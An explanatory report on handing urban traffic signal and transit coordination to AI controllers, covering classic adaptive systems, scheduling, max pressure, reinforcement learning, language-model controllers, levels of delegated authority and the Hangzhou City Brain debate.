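# Delegating the Coordination of Urban Traffic and Transit to AI Systems

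## How cities control traffic and transit, and what can be handed to AI

Coordinating traffic and transit in a large city requires constant decisions about how long each signal stays green, whether an early bus should wait at a stop, which train leaves a junction first and which van takes which parcel. Engineers and dispatchers used to make these decisions, either directly or through fixed rules. Cities are now starting to pass some of them to AI controllers, software that uses learning, search or language-model reasoning to choose signal timings, vehicle movements or dispatch orders.

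Much of this work was automated long before anyone called it AI. Digital computers began running urban signals in the early 1960s, and about 250 such systems were operating worldwide by the start of the 1980s, according to *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981), a report on a signal system described below. That system uses adaptive control, which recalculates timings from live sensor data and may or may not involve machine learning. So a newer controller, whether it searches for good schedules (as Surtrac does) or learns by trial and error, will often replace older software rather than a person.

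### Phase, cycle, split and offset

The movements through a junction cannot all get a green light at once, so engineers group them into phases. Movements in the same phase get green together. North–south traffic might share a phase with the pedestrians who cross beside it, while east–west traffic waits for the next one. The cycle is the time for one full round of phases, and the split is each phase's share of that time. The offset is how much later the cycle starts at one junction than at a neighbouring one.

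Suppose a group of cars (a platoon) takes 50 seconds to drive between two junctions that both run a 100-second cycle. With an offset of 50 seconds, the second light turns green just as the platoon arrives. A platoon going the other way leaves at second 50 and reaches the first junction at second 100, just as that light turns green again. This is the "single alternate" pattern in *Signal Timing on a Shoestring*, a US Federal Highway Administration manual for agencies with small budgets. It works only while the travel time stays the same. If congestion stretches the trip to 65 seconds, the platoon arrives 15 seconds into the green and its tail may meet red.

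Junctions coordinated as a group must run the same cycle length or a multiple of it, so if three of them need 75, 80 and 110 seconds, all three run at 110. People at the two quieter junctions then wait longer than their own traffic requires.

### Webster's formula, and what a stale plan costs

How long should a cycle be? Every change of phase wastes a few seconds while one stream clears the junction and the next gets moving. Short cycles have many changes in an hour and lose a lot of time that way; long cycles keep people waiting for their turn. F. V. Webster of Britain's Road Research Laboratory derived a formula for the cycle that minimises delay, and the University of Idaho's *Cycle Length Determination*, a short teaching text, describes it as the basis of many design manuals:

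C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

C is the cycle length in seconds, L is the lost time per cycle, and Y is the sum of the flow ratios of the critical phases. A flow ratio is the rate at which traffic arrives divided by the saturation flow, which is the rate at which a queue drains while the light is green. The Federal Highway Administration normally uses a saturation flow of 1,900 vehicles per hour per lane.

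If an avenue with a flow ratio of 0.40 meets a cross street with a ratio of 0.30, and the lost time is 8 seconds, then Y is 0.70 and the cycle is 17 divided by 0.30, or about 57 seconds. Subtracting the lost time leaves 49 seconds of green. Dividing that in proportion to the flows gives the avenue 28 seconds and the cross street 21. The avenue needs green for 40% of the cycle and gets it for 49%, which leaves spare capacity for a busy minute.

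If traffic grows until the ratios are 0.50 and 0.35 but the plan stays the same, the avenue needs 50% of the cycle and still gets 49%. At the standard saturation flow, 950 vehicles an hour arrive in each lane and about 933 get through, so the queue grows by about 17 vehicles per lane for every hour the peak lasts. The cross street needs 35% and gets 37%, so drivers there may notice nothing wrong.

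Moving one second of green from the cross street to the avenue would give both streets just enough green for average traffic, so one busier cycle would leave cars behind. The formula gives a longer cycle instead, about 113 seconds with greens of 62 and 43 seconds, because the same 8 lost seconds then take up 7% of the time rather than 14%.

That figure of 113 should not be used directly at an intersection. The Federal Highway Administration warns that the equation becomes unstable as demand approaches capacity and advises against using it there. The equation also assumes random arrivals and fixed timings, which are rare on American streets. Pedestrian crossings also limit how short the cycle can be. If a crossing needs 20 seconds for walk, clearance and yellow, and its phase gets a quarter of the cycle, the cycle must last at least 80 seconds, regardless of car traffic.

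### From fixed plans to SCOOT and SCATS

The oldest computerised method stores such timings in advance as fixed-time plans. A plan typically has a cycle of 40 to 120 seconds and runs for between 15 minutes and several hours before the next one takes over. The Federal Highway Administration's rule of thumb is at least four plans for each group of signals: morning peak, average day, afternoon peak and evening. The weakness of these plans is that they depend on counts of how many vehicles turn left, turn right and go straight on. Collecting these counts is the most expensive part of preparing a plan, and Hunt and colleagues found that in many towns they were often months or years out of date, so the avenue with 49% of the cycle is a fairly ordinary case.

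Vehicle-actuated signals deal with part of the problem at the junction itself. Detectors (wire loops in the road, cameras or radar) register waiting and approaching vehicles. Each phase starts with a minimum green, and new arrivals extend it until the gap between vehicles grows too long or the green reaches its maximum. The controller can skip a phase that nobody is waiting for. Actuated control has no fixed cycle unless the junction belongs to a coordinated system, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Coordinated junctions share a common cycle and use force-offs. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) defines these as points in the cycle where a phase must end even if cars are still coming, so that the next junction's platoon gets its green on time.

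SCOOT and SCATS, which British and Australian government engineers developed mainly in the 1970s, also adjust the coordination, but in quite different ways.

SCOOT (Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique) adjusts signals by forecasting when vehicles will reach them. Its detectors sit far upstream, ideally just past the previous junction. The computer records how traffic over each detector rises and falls during a cycle, then adds the usual driving time to the stop line to estimate arrivals. Vehicles due to arrive during red join a predicted queue, which drains at the saturation rate during green. The software tests small changes to split, cycle and offset in this model and makes only those predicted to help. According to PIARC, the World Road Association, it typically tries to minimise the sum of average queue length and the number of stops across the network.

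The forecast can be wrong because some drivers park or turn off before they reach the stop line, and a queue may drain more slowly than the engineers specified. Hunt and colleagues therefore built in checks. If vehicles stand on the upstream detector before the predicted queue should have reached it, the model is probably underestimating the queue. The same detector shows when a queue could soon block the junction behind it, and the software can shift green time to prevent that.

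SCATS (the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System) relies on measurements at the stop line instead of such a forecast. It measures how fully traffic used the green time, called the degree of saturation, and a regional computer applies rules to adjust the cycle length, splits and offsets for the next cycles. The local controller can still shorten or skip a phase. As traffic changes, SCATS also joins junctions to neighbouring groups or releases them, which engineers call "marriage and divorce".

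An older National Academies review of ten adaptive systems found no hard evidence that systems that act ahead of traffic outperform those that react to it, or that faster adjustment is always better. SCATS was the only purely reactive system of the ten and among the most widely used. The lack of evidence matters when a vendor presents better prediction as a benefit in itself.

After surveys covering 62 signals in Glasgow and Coventry, Hunt and colleagues estimated that SCOOT, an adaptive control system, cut vehicle delay by about 12% compared with good, up-to-date fixed plans. A later abstract, *Dynamic traffic control system split cycle and offset optimisation technique SCOOT*, repeats that figure and adds a saving of 20% over plans about three years old. The difference suggests that a sizeable part of the benefit over old plans comes from not being out of date, which a city could also get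 by paying for new traffic counts to update its plans. The 12% figure comes from the laboratory that led SCOOT's development, and it measures delay to vehicles, not to the people in them or on foot.

Both systems are still in service, and the distinction between them and AI controllers has become less clear. TRL Software, which sells SCOOT, now advertises a version named SCOOT 8AI on its *SCOOT* page. The company claims that over 350 towns and cities use SCOOT and that the software can predict and prevent congestion. Transport for London is replacing SCOOT with FUSION, a system it developed with the equipment maker Yunex Traffic.

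### The transit control room

Buses and trains have their own control rooms. On frequent routes, dispatchers regulate the headway, the time between successive vehicles, because passengers who turn up without a timetable care about the gap rather than the schedule. Dispatchers follow vehicle positions on screens and talk to drivers by radio. When a gap opens, they may hold the vehicle in front for a minute or two, turn a late one round before the end of the line, or send out a spare. Without such intervention, buses on a busy route tend to bunch. On railways, controllers also decide the order of trains at junctions, while separate safety equipment keeps the trains apart.

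Dispatchers spend much of their day on problems that involve little calculation, such as drivers reaching the end of their legal hours, passengers falling ill, and police closing roads. Software that proposes a two-minute hold does not handle these problems for them.

Signal priority involves both traffic and transit control rooms. When a bus approaches, the signal extends its green or starts the next green early. According to TRL Software's *Split Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique*, SCOOT gained active bus priority in version 3.1, which used vehicle-location data. In SCATS, a high-priority tram can call its phase immediately and skip the others. According to the National Academies, though, most adaptive systems granted priority at the local controller and did not weigh transit delay against other travelers' delay across the network. Often the road authority runs the signals and a separate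 operator runs the buses, so nobody can make that trade-off for the whole city. An AI controller that covered both would be making a decision for which no single organization is currently responsible.

### The conflict monitor and the fallback

A conflict monitor in the roadside cabinet checks the lamps, regardless of what chooses the signal timings. It is separate hardware that puts the junction into a safe flashing mode if conflicting greens appear. The *Traffic Signal Program Handbook* (Balke, Sunkari and colleagues, 2023) lists what the monitor checks for: voltage on the lamps of conflicting movements, missing voltage where a signal should be lit, and an improper supply voltage inside the controller. In newer cabinets, the monitor also compares what the controller requested with what the lamp switches did.

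When it finds a fault, the junction usually switches to flashing red on all approaches, which American drivers treat as an all-way stop. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* guidance prescribes all-red flash for every such malfunction in Texas. Caltrans' *California MUTCD* (2026) requires green lights to stay dark in flashing mode, with a narrow exception for some green arrows.

The monitor protects well against a dangerous display but not against a bad timing plan. A controller that gave the cross street two minutes of green and the avenue ten seconds, with proper yellows in between, would pass every check on that list.

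A fallback covers the milder failures. It is a simpler mode, most often a fixed-time plan stored in the cabinet, that takes over when the main controller stops or someone switches it off. If a SCATS junction loses its link to the regional computer, for example, the local controller carries on alone. Traffic keeps moving, but the timings may be as outdated as those in the example above, because engineers have little reason to update a plan that rarely runs.

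### Three levels of authority

How much a city hands over is a separate matter from how clever the software is. Three levels are useful here.

Under **advice**, the AI proposes changes and a person applies them. The National Academies describe an adaptive system, then new in New York City, that fed detector data into a detailed traffic model and used it to simulate various control strategies within 15 minutes. Their review treats it as the extreme case of modelling, but staff had to confirm the strategy by hand before it took effect.

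Under **bounded control**, the AI acts within limits that a separate system enforces. SCOOT and SCATS, for example, change timings all day without human approval, but minimum greens and clearance times still apply, and the conflict monitor serves as a backstop. Systems differ considerably in how much they control within those limits. SCATS lets the local controller end a green when traffic runs out, while RHODES, an adaptive system from the University of Arizona, orders the green to end based on its own traffic estimate.

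Under **full delegation**, the AI coordinates whole services without prior approval. A ride-hailing platform, for example, matches drivers with passengers across an entire city without a dispatcher approving each match. A bad match delays one passenger by a few minutes, and that passenger is the company's own customer. The equivalent for a city would be one system that sets the signals, holds buses, sends out spare ones and reroutes delivery vans, with staff reviewing its decisions afterwards.

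## How the AI controllers decide

A signal controller repeatedly chooses the next phase, however much authority the city has given it. Some AI controllers compute a schedule, some compare queues, some apply a policy learned in a simulator, and the newest prompt a language model with a description of the junction. The method determines which detectors a city must install, how fast its computers must respond, and how much an engineer can later learn about why traffic on a street was held.

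### Surtrac: signals as a scheduling problem

Surtrac (Scalable Urban Traffic Control), a system from Carnegie Mellon University, began running nine signals in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district in June 2012. *Coping with Real-World Challenges in Real-Time Urban Traffic Control* (Xie, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes a scheduler that treats a junction like a workshop machine that can work on only one job at a time.

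A job is a group of vehicles travelling close together. For each group, the software stores how many vehicles it contains, when it will arrive and when the last vehicle will have left. Groups on the same approach stay in order, so the scheduler only has to decide the order in which groups from different approaches go. It uses dynamic programming, which builds a full schedule from the best partial ones instead of trying every possible order. It then keeps the schedule with the least total delay. Minimum green times and clearance times still apply.

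Suppose the avenue has green but is empty, three cars are waiting on the side street, and ten cars will reach the junction along the avenue in 12 seconds. Each car needs 2 seconds to cross, the value Xie and colleagues use in their simulations, and each change of phase takes 5 seconds. There are two possible orders:

- Side street first: its three cars start after 5 seconds and finish after 11. The avenue gets its green back at second 16, so its ten cars each wait 4 seconds. The total delay is 3 × 5 plus 10 × 4, or 55 vehicle-seconds.
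- Avenue first: the ten cars pass without stopping and finish at second 32. The side street starts at second 37, by which time its three cars have waited 111 vehicle-seconds between them.

So the side street goes first. If the platoon were 8 seconds closer, only 4 seconds away, the same calculation would give 135 and 87, and the avenue would keep its green. A pedestrian pressing the button would also change the calculation, because the walk time typically adds 20 seconds or more to the minimum green.

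Surtrac carries out only the start of the schedule and recomputes the rest as new detections come in, an approach engineers call a rolling horizon. In East Liberty, a junction's own detectors give it little warning, because the roads between junctions average 272 feet and a car at 25 miles an hour covers that in about seven seconds.

Each junction therefore sends its neighbours its expected outflow, calculated from its schedule and the share of cars that recently turned each way. If ten cars are due to leave and seven in ten usually go straight on, the next junction adds a group of seven to its own schedule. It then includes those cars in its own outflow message, so information about a platoon can reach several junctions ahead without a central computer. Each junction plans as if its neighbours will keep to their schedules. Because they sometimes don't, Surtrac has extra routines that prevent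 queues from blocking the junction behind and stop two neighbours from endlessly revising their plans in response to each other.

All of this depends on counting cars. Surtrac detects them by video at the stop line, further back on the approach and on the exits. An overcount wastes a few seconds of green light. An undercount is worse, because it leaves cars behind and the software's queue estimate still omits them in later cycles. Xie and colleagues made the software correct for undercounts. For example, if the upstream camera registers eight cars for every ten that leave at the stop line, the software scales up later counts by the same ratio.

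A bus that picks up passengers at the stop line holds up the queue behind it during green. In the team's simulations, the software treated an approach as blocked after 12 seconds without a departure and became more likely to serve another street. This shortened bus trips when stops lasted 40 seconds but lengthened them when stops lasted 20 seconds.

If the agency keeps the data, an engineer can reconstruct any decision from the forecast groups and the predicted delay under each order (55 against 111 in the example). The engineer can also use the data to check whether a wrong count or arrival time caused a bad decision. Grouping the cars makes the calculation small enough to keep up with second-by-second changes in traffic. The team reports that the system cut average travel times by 25% in its first test drives.

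### Max pressure: comparing queues

Max pressure does without the forecast. Pravin Varaiya, an engineer, published the rule in 2013. For each phase, the controller adds up the following product over all the movements in that phase, and the phase with the highest total gets green:

pressure = c × (upstream queue − downstream queue)

Here c is the saturation flow, as in Webster's formula.

Suppose all saturation flows at a junction are equal. Phase A has 12 cars waiting and 9 on the road ahead, so its pressure is 3. Phase B has 8 waiting and 1 ahead, so its pressure is 7. B gets green although A's queue is longer. Green for A would mostly move cars from one queue to the back of another, and if the road ahead filled up, cars would block the junction. Saturation flow matters where streets differ in width. If A's queue could drain three times as fast as B's, A's weighted pressure would be 9 against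 B's 7, and A would get green.

The arithmetic takes almost no time, and each junction can do it separately. A resident who wants to know why A had to wait can get a complete answer in four numbers. Sensing is more demanding because the rule requires queue lengths on both the approaches and the exits, broken down by where the cars are heading.

The rule also excludes vehicles that have not yet joined the queue, even a platoon five seconds away. It does not account for waiting time either, so a lone car on a side street, with a pressure of 1, could wait indefinitely beside a busy avenue unless engineers add a maximum red time.

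### Reinforcement learning: a policy from trial and error

A reinforcement-learning controller learns a rule for choosing signal phases by trial and error. Engineers first define the state, the information the controller receives, such as the queue on each lane and the current phase. The action is the phase it picks. The reward is the number it receives afterwards, such as the negative of the total queue, which is −12 when 12 cars are waiting. Choosing the reward is as much a public decision as a technical one, since this version counts a full bus the same as a car.

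Q-learning, the standard textbook method, estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The value is the total reward to expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the method corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this update, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. The discount factor γ sets how much weight future rewards get, and the learning rate α scales each correction.

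Suppose the current estimate for giving the avenue green is −40. The controller tries it, 12 cars are left waiting, and the best value in the new state is −35. With γ at 0.9, the result implies a value of −12 + 0.9 × (−35) = −43.5, so the old estimate was too high. With α at 0.1, the estimate becomes −40.35. After many such corrections, the controller picks the phase with the highest value.

A full table of these values would be impossibly large. A junction with eight lanes, each holding between 0 and 20 cars, has about 38 billion possible combinations of queues. Developers therefore train a neural network to estimate values for new combinations from similar ones in its training data.

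The trial and error has to take place in a simulator, because a controller learns that an action is bad by trying it, and on a street many of those attempts would cause traffic jams. The simulator generates vehicles, moves them according to the signals and returns the resulting queues. It can simulate an hour of traffic in much less than an hour. But the controller adapts to the simulator's drivers and detectors, so it performs worse when real ones behave differently. This drop in performance is called the sim-to-real gap.

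Training AI to control many junctions is much harder than training it to control one. A single controller running 16 junctions with four phases each would have to choose among about 4.3 billion combinations at every step. Developers usually give each junction its own learner instead, but then the traffic reaching each junction depends on neighbouring learners whose behaviour keeps changing as they train. An action that used to clear the queue may stop working even though demand hasn't changed.

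Choosing the reward is also difficult. A junction that holds cars back to protect the next one lengthens its own queue and shortens the next junction's. A reward based only on its own queue penalises it for doing this. A reward based on the whole network avoids that problem, but barely shows which of the 16 junctions affected the result.

One common response is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the learners train in the simulator on information from the whole network, and each then acts on local data. *Multi-Intersection Signal Control Based on Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* says this approach overcomes poor convergence, meaning training that never settles on a good policy. But it objects to treating the network's reward as a plain sum of junction rewards when the junctions differ so much. It also says that having all junctions decide at the same moment is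 a strong assumption. For example, a junction with a long pedestrian crossing will rarely change phase at the same time as one that has none.

Policies learned this way often transfer badly to new streets. In *CoLLMLight*, Yuan, Lai and Liu (2026) trained nine reinforcement-learning controllers on an invented grid of 16 junctions, then tested them without retraining in simulations of districts in New York, Jinan and Hangzhou. Max pressure, which needs no training, gave shorter average travel times than seven of the nine controllers in New York and all nine in Jinan and Hangzhou.

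The test put the learned controllers at a disadvantage. A city would normally train a controller on its own street layout, and all nine used the same training settings rather than settings tuned to each. Even so, a city that extends a learned controller to another district will probably need to retrain it, or at least test it again.

Once trained, the network can produce a decision in a fraction of a second. It needs the same inputs it had in training, so if the simulator supplied exact queue lengths, the street's detectors must too. The reasons for its decisions are hard to determine. An engineer can see, for example, that the avenue scored −40 and the side street −52, but not what in the traffic caused the difference.

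### CoLLMLight: a language model that picks the phase

A language model works on text, so developers turn the detector readings into a written description and have the model choose a signal phase. LLMLight, an earlier system, does this separately at each junction. Yuan and colleagues designed CoLLMLight, which adds cooperation between neighbouring junctions. This cooperation is slow because a model needs several seconds to work through the effects on surrounding junctions.

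In the first version of the system, Yuan, Lai and Liu (2025) saved time by matching the amount of reasoning to the traffic. The model skipped the analysis when no neighbouring lane was congested, wrote a short analysis when one was, and forecast the effect of each possible phase when several were. The signal still had to wait for the reasoning to finish. The 2026 version splits the work into two processes that run in parallel.

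One process reasons about how the junction should cooperate with its neighbours. For each lane at these junctions, it receives the number of queued and moving vehicles, the average waiting time and the share of the lane that is occupied, along with recent readings and signal choices. It identifies the critical lanes, analyses how the junctions affect each other, and writes guidance. The other process picks the signal phase from the current readings and the latest stored guidance, without waiting for new guidance.

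In one simulated case, the north and west approaches both had long queues, but only the west approach had room on the road ahead. The stored guidance was to release north–south traffic if its road ahead was clear, and otherwise to release east–west traffic. The deciding process chose east–west. A general-purpose model of the same size, in the same framework, chose north–south and gave a fluent justification. Max pressure also accounts for a blocked road ahead, by subtracting the downstream queue, so this case alone does not justify using a language model.

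Running on two graphics processors, Yuan and colleagues' system took 1.02 seconds to pick a phase for one junction and 2.46 seconds when handling ten. LLMLight, which does all its reasoning before it decides, took between 3.63 and 5.06 seconds. Yuan and colleagues point out that their system's times are shorter than a typical yellow light, but they did not simulate communication delays.

The comparison with the yellow suits their set-up, in which every green lasts 30 seconds before the model chooses again. A controller that extends a green car by car has less time, because it must decide before the yellow starts whether to end the green. *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists fixed durations and hallucination (statements that do not match the facts) among the limitations of existing language-model controllers. Smaller models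 may ease the time pressure. *Traffic-R1* (2026) presents one that runs in real time on the kind of chips used in phones.

CoLLMLight's training also includes reinforcement learning. The simulator tries each phase to find the one that leads to the shortest average queue over time. The model receives a reward of +1 for choosing that phase and −1 for any other. A separate reward encourages reasoning that is short and useful to the decision.

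The table gives average travel times in seconds from the simulations by Yuan and colleagues. For New York, it uses the lighter of their two traffic datasets. All the learning controllers trained only on the invented grid.

| Controller | New York (196 junctions) | Jinan (12) | Hangzhou (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time plan | 1,536 | 441 | 616 |
| Max pressure | 1,223 | 273 | 325 |
| Best of nine reinforcement-learning controllers | 1,038 | 310 | 327 |
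| LLMLight | 1,187 | 269 | 312 |
| CoLLMLight without the cooperative reasoning | 1,155 | 267 | 309 |
| CoLLMLight | 1,000 | 268 | 309 |

Compared with max pressure, CoLLMLight cut travel time by 18% in New York, but only by 2% in Jinan and 5% in Hangzhou. Its reasoning about neighbouring intersections made almost no difference in those two smaller networks. On the training grid, travel time averaged 622 seconds with the best reinforcement-learning controller and 869 with CoLLMLight. CoLLMLight's advantage is therefore in unfamiliar networks, especially large ones. A town with a dozen signals could get most of the benefit from max pressure.

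Running the reasoning separately had no measurable effect on travel time, which in New York was 1,006 seconds when the signals waited for the reasoning and 1,000 when they did not. The system also tolerated poor connections, as travel time in New York rose by less than 3% when data from one neighbour failed to arrive half the time. But it needs lane-by-lane waiting times and occupancy from several junctions, not just a vehicle count. *VLMLight* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead feeds a model images from a traffic simulator.

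Unlike the methods above, CoLLMLight produces a written reason for each choice. Four transport researchers rated 100 samples of its reasoning and decisions for qualities such as clarity, consistency and awareness of risk, giving an average of 4.73 out of 5. The ratings indicate that the text is readable and fits the traffic data, but they cannot show that it describes what actually determined the choice. Caution is warranted because the general-purpose model gave a fluent justification for the wrong phase.

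### Language models that adjust an existing controller

A city can also keep its conventional controller and use a language model only for situations the controller handles badly. Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) argue for this arrangement in *Virtual Traffic Police*. They think language models are too prone to hallucination to run signals directly, and too slow for phase changes, which they say require a response in under a second. Replacing a city's existing equipment would also be expensive.

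Their design handles incidents by having a language model adjust the saturation flows that max pressure relies on. Engineers enter these figures in advance, and a crash makes them wrong. Suppose a crash blocks phase B in the earlier example. Its cars cannot leave, so the queue grows from 8 to 20, the pressure rises to 19, and the controller keeps giving B the green. If the language model sets B's saturation flow to zero, A gets the green. If it only halves the figure, B's pressure is still 9.5 against A's 3, so B keeps the green.

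Wei and colleagues saw the same kind of error in a test with roadworks. The model set the closed lane's weight to zero when it could draw on reports of similar incidents, but only to 0.5 when it could not.

The procedure starts with a description of the incident's time, place and type. A search finds similar past reports, and the model infers how much capacity each lane has lost and writes new weights. A second run of the model then checks whether the capacity changes make sense and whether the adjustments fit the severity of the incident and apply to the right lanes.

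A language model therefore checks the output of a language model, but in the published algorithm the new weights reach the controller even if the check fails. The result of the check goes into the database of past incidents, where it can improve the next response. In one simulation, the database at first held nothing about elderly pedestrians who walk slowly. The share of them who finished crossing during green rose from 84% on the first encounter to 99% on the second.

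The tests covered a single simulated junction. In heavy traffic with a crash, the language model reduced average delay under max pressure from 306 to 232 seconds. Wei and colleagues also tried it with model predictive control, which, like Surtrac, plans ahead and carries out only the first step. In the same conditions, the delay fell from 216 to 185 seconds. Model predictive control without a language model (216 seconds) did better than max pressure with one (232), so a city might gain more from changing the underlying controller than from adding a language model. Without past reports to draw on, the language model sometimes increased delays. During roadworks in moderate traffic, it raised the delay under model predictive control from 55 to 60 seconds.

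Speed matters less in this arrangement, because a lane closure lasts far longer than the model takes to respond and the ordinary controller keeps working in the meantime. An engineer can review both the model's reasoning and the weights it changed, though the weights are easier to verify. Finding out about the incident is the harder requirement. Wei and colleagues assume that a description is available from cameras or drivers' reports, so their results do not cover incidents that go unreported or are reported as being in the wrong lane.

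*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026) describes a system with fixed rules between the language model and the signal. An LSTM (long short-term memory network, a neural network for sequential data) uses the past 120 seconds of traffic to forecast the next 60. A conventional controller then scores the signal phases and proposes an action. The language model reviews the proposal only when queues or waiting times rise sharply, or when the two best phases score almost the same. It can accept, reject or adjust the action, and it writes an explanation.

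A filter checks the model's recommendation before it reaches the signal, applying a minimum green of 10 seconds, a maximum of 45, a 3-second yellow, and any pedestrian or emergency-vehicle requests. If a green has already lasted 25 seconds and the model recommends 30 more, the filter can cut the extension to 20. If the model's answer is in the wrong format, the system discards it and uses the original proposal.

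The design needs queue lengths, waiting times, vehicle counts, speeds and occupancy every 10 seconds. There is no evidence yet that it shortens waits, as Shi labels the published results as illustrative figures to be replaced with real simulation output. The filter does not depend on those results, since it applies the same limits however the language model behaves. Like the conflict monitor, though, it would allow a poor choice of which street gets the green light.

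## Three views on how much control to hand over

Engineers could put Shi's filter around almost any of these controllers. How tight to make the limits and how many services to hand over are policy questions, and people who know the technology well disagree about them. The Chinese technology company Alibaba built a system meant to coordinate a whole city. Other engineers want AI to propose or adjust timings while simpler systems and accountable staff keep final authority. Ben Green, an American researcher who has designed technology for the city of Boston, argues that efficiency is a political goal and that residents lose their say over it once it is hidden in software.

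### Full delegation: one system for the whole city

Delays spread quickly. Suppose a van breaks down at the end of a block during the busy peak in the Webster example, when 950 vehicles an hour arrive in each lane. A block of 272 feet, the average in East Liberty, holds about eleven queued cars per lane. The blocked lane fills in about 40 seconds, and the queue then backs up into the previous junction, stopping the cross street and any bus on it. By then a dispatcher may have noticed the van on a screen, but would still have to call the signal operators, who often work for another organisation.

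Wang Jian, who chaired Alibaba's technology committee, coined the term "City Brain" for software that would respond on this scale. In a November 2017 article, he complained that traffic lights and traffic cameras sat on the same pole but shared no data. One city's cameras recorded more video in a day than a person could watch in 100 years, so cities deleted most of it or stored it and never looked at it again. By this argument, engineers who time signals from old traffic counts are wasting current information that the city's cameras already collect.

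Alibaba announced City Brain in its home city, Hangzhou, in October 2016. A pilot had started in the Xiaoshan district the month before, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba Cloud to use artificial intelligence to smooth Hangzhou traffic flow*. Alibaba's computing division, Alibaba Cloud, promised that the system would adjust lights on the spot and extend a green automatically when a vehicle changed direction. *City brain*, a technical paper on the platform, describes a sequence of video recognition, prediction, decision-making and "intervention".

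Two years later the system covered 420 square kilometres and more than 1,300 traffic lights, according to *Alibaba Cloud Launched ‘ET City Brain 2.0’ in Hangzhou* (2018), a report from Alibaba's own news site, Alizila. If each of those lights ran four phases in a 100-second cycle, the system would start 52 phases every second, too many for a control room to approve one at a time. When the software detected accidents, however, it sent alerts to the phones of more than 200 traffic officers. So even with City Brain, Hangzhou handed over some decisions completely and left others to people.

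Alibaba Cloud wanted City Brain to run more than signals. On its *City Brain* page, it claims that the software adjusts bus frequencies, sets shuttle routes and controls taxi dispatch around stations and large venues, using data from video, navigation apps, phone carriers and Wi-Fi probes. If a delayed train brings in 800 people after the last bus has left, longer green lights outside the station won't help them unless there are shuttles and taxis to carry them. At present, three or four organisations would have to agree on how to coordinate the signals and vehicles while the passengers wait. Wang wrote that the Suzhou police planned a pilot that would pool data from the transport, tourism, rail and city administration departments.

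Alibaba and the Chinese press most often use an ambulance as their example. *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (Li, 2018) describes a run of seven kilometres through 21 traffic lights in Xiaoshan. The trip normally took nearly half an hour, but with City Brain changing the lights it took about 14 minutes. That saves a little over 40 seconds per light, or about one red at each. Controlling each junction separately can't achieve this, because the queue three junctions ahead has to start moving well before the ambulance arrives. The run was a staged test. Wang claims similar results from real emergencies, saying the system gave priority to more than 120 ambulances and halved their average arrival time.

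Wang also thinks the software could save land. At the 2018 launch he pointed out that 20% of Hangzhou's roads were under construction, and he proposed making the other 80% work better instead and building homes on the land saved. A city that did this would rely on the software for its road capacity and could not easily switch it off later.

The published results come mostly from Alibaba and do not always match. Wang wrote that City Brain cut passage time by 15.3% at 128 junctions. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* instead reports a 15.3% rise in average speed at the same number of junctions. On a ten-minute trip, the cut in passage time would save 92 seconds and the rise in speed would save 80. Alibaba also said that Hangzhou had dropped from 5th to 57th among China's most congested cities, though a city's rank can improve because traffic elsewhere gets worse.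 CNN (2019) spoke to a ride-hailing driver who had once needed 40 minutes to drive three kilometres and said that conditions were now much better.

Other cities bought the system anyway, including Suzhou, Quzhou and Macao, according to Yicai Global. Kuala Lumpur became the first customer outside China. Hangzhou launched a third version in 2025. Some commentators have objected to the price, often hundreds of millions of renminbi, and asked what a smaller place would get for it.

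Surveillance is the more serious objection. Federico Cugurullo (2021), in *One AI to rule them all*, traces City Brain's expansion from traffic into waste, energy, healthcare, supply chains and finance. The platform is modular, so Alibaba can keep adding functions, and each can use data the city collected for another purpose, such as camera images taken to count cars. Cugurullo adds that most citizens cannot understand a system that holds a great deal of data about them, and that it concentrates power once divided among many offices. He accepts, however, that smoother traffic could reduce carbon emissions if car ownership does not rise much.

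Cugurullo goes further and claims that this expansion has no end. The architecture does permit endless expansion, but a city government can refuse to buy the next module. His worry about reused data has more support, some of it from Wang. Wang listed 500 automatic alarms a day for "criminal activity" among the system's achievements, along with the shorter trips. Yicai Global describes what seem to be the same alarms as traffic incidents. One version may be a translation error, but residents would want to know whether the cameras were used to find crashes or suspects.

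Wang sees the unification that Cugurullo fears as the remedy for waste. At a conference covered by TechNode (2018), he said that cities were burdening themselves with too many smart systems and that putting ten cameras on one pole was not a smart plan. He and Cugurullo largely agree about what City Brain does, but disagree about whether a city should want one system to do it.

### Bounded control: keep the limits and the final say

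In Boston, Google's Green Light project uses AI to recommend changes to the timing of existing traffic lights, but it does not control any of them. It models traffic from Google Maps driving trends. Much like Wang, Google says on a City of Boston page that many lights run on outdated settings because good data are hard and expensive for traffic engineers to get. Green Light sends only a few recommendations a week, and city engineers review each one before they apply it, according to Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (2025). A third of the monitored intersections have no connection to the city's management center, so the software could not retime those remotely even if Boston wanted it to.

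This is advice, the lowest of the three levels of authority. The designs by Wei and colleagues and by Shi go one step further by letting a language model's changes take effect without a person's approval, within limits enforced by a conventional controller or a fixed filter. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states the general position as "bounded orchestration rather than replacement", with hard constraints, safety fallback and final authority left to accountable people or to systems that engineers can verify independently.

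The case for limits is that engineers can check them. Nobody can test a learned controller on every one of the billions of queue combinations that a single junction can produce. A rule that the green on a certain crossing must last at least 20 seconds is much easier to verify, because the program that enforces it only compares two numbers. The rule also keeps working when the vendor updates the controller's software.

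The SCOOT figures suggest that such limits need not eliminate the benefit. If delay under a three-year-old plan is 100, it is 80 under SCOOT and, given SCOOT's 12% saving over fresh plans, about 91 under a fresh one. So roughly 9 of the 20 points come from replacing the old plan, which engineers could do with a tool like Green Light that only gives advice. The other 11 come from continuous adjustment, which SCOOT does within minimum greens and clearance times. Surtrac, which cut travel times by 25%, also works within these limits.

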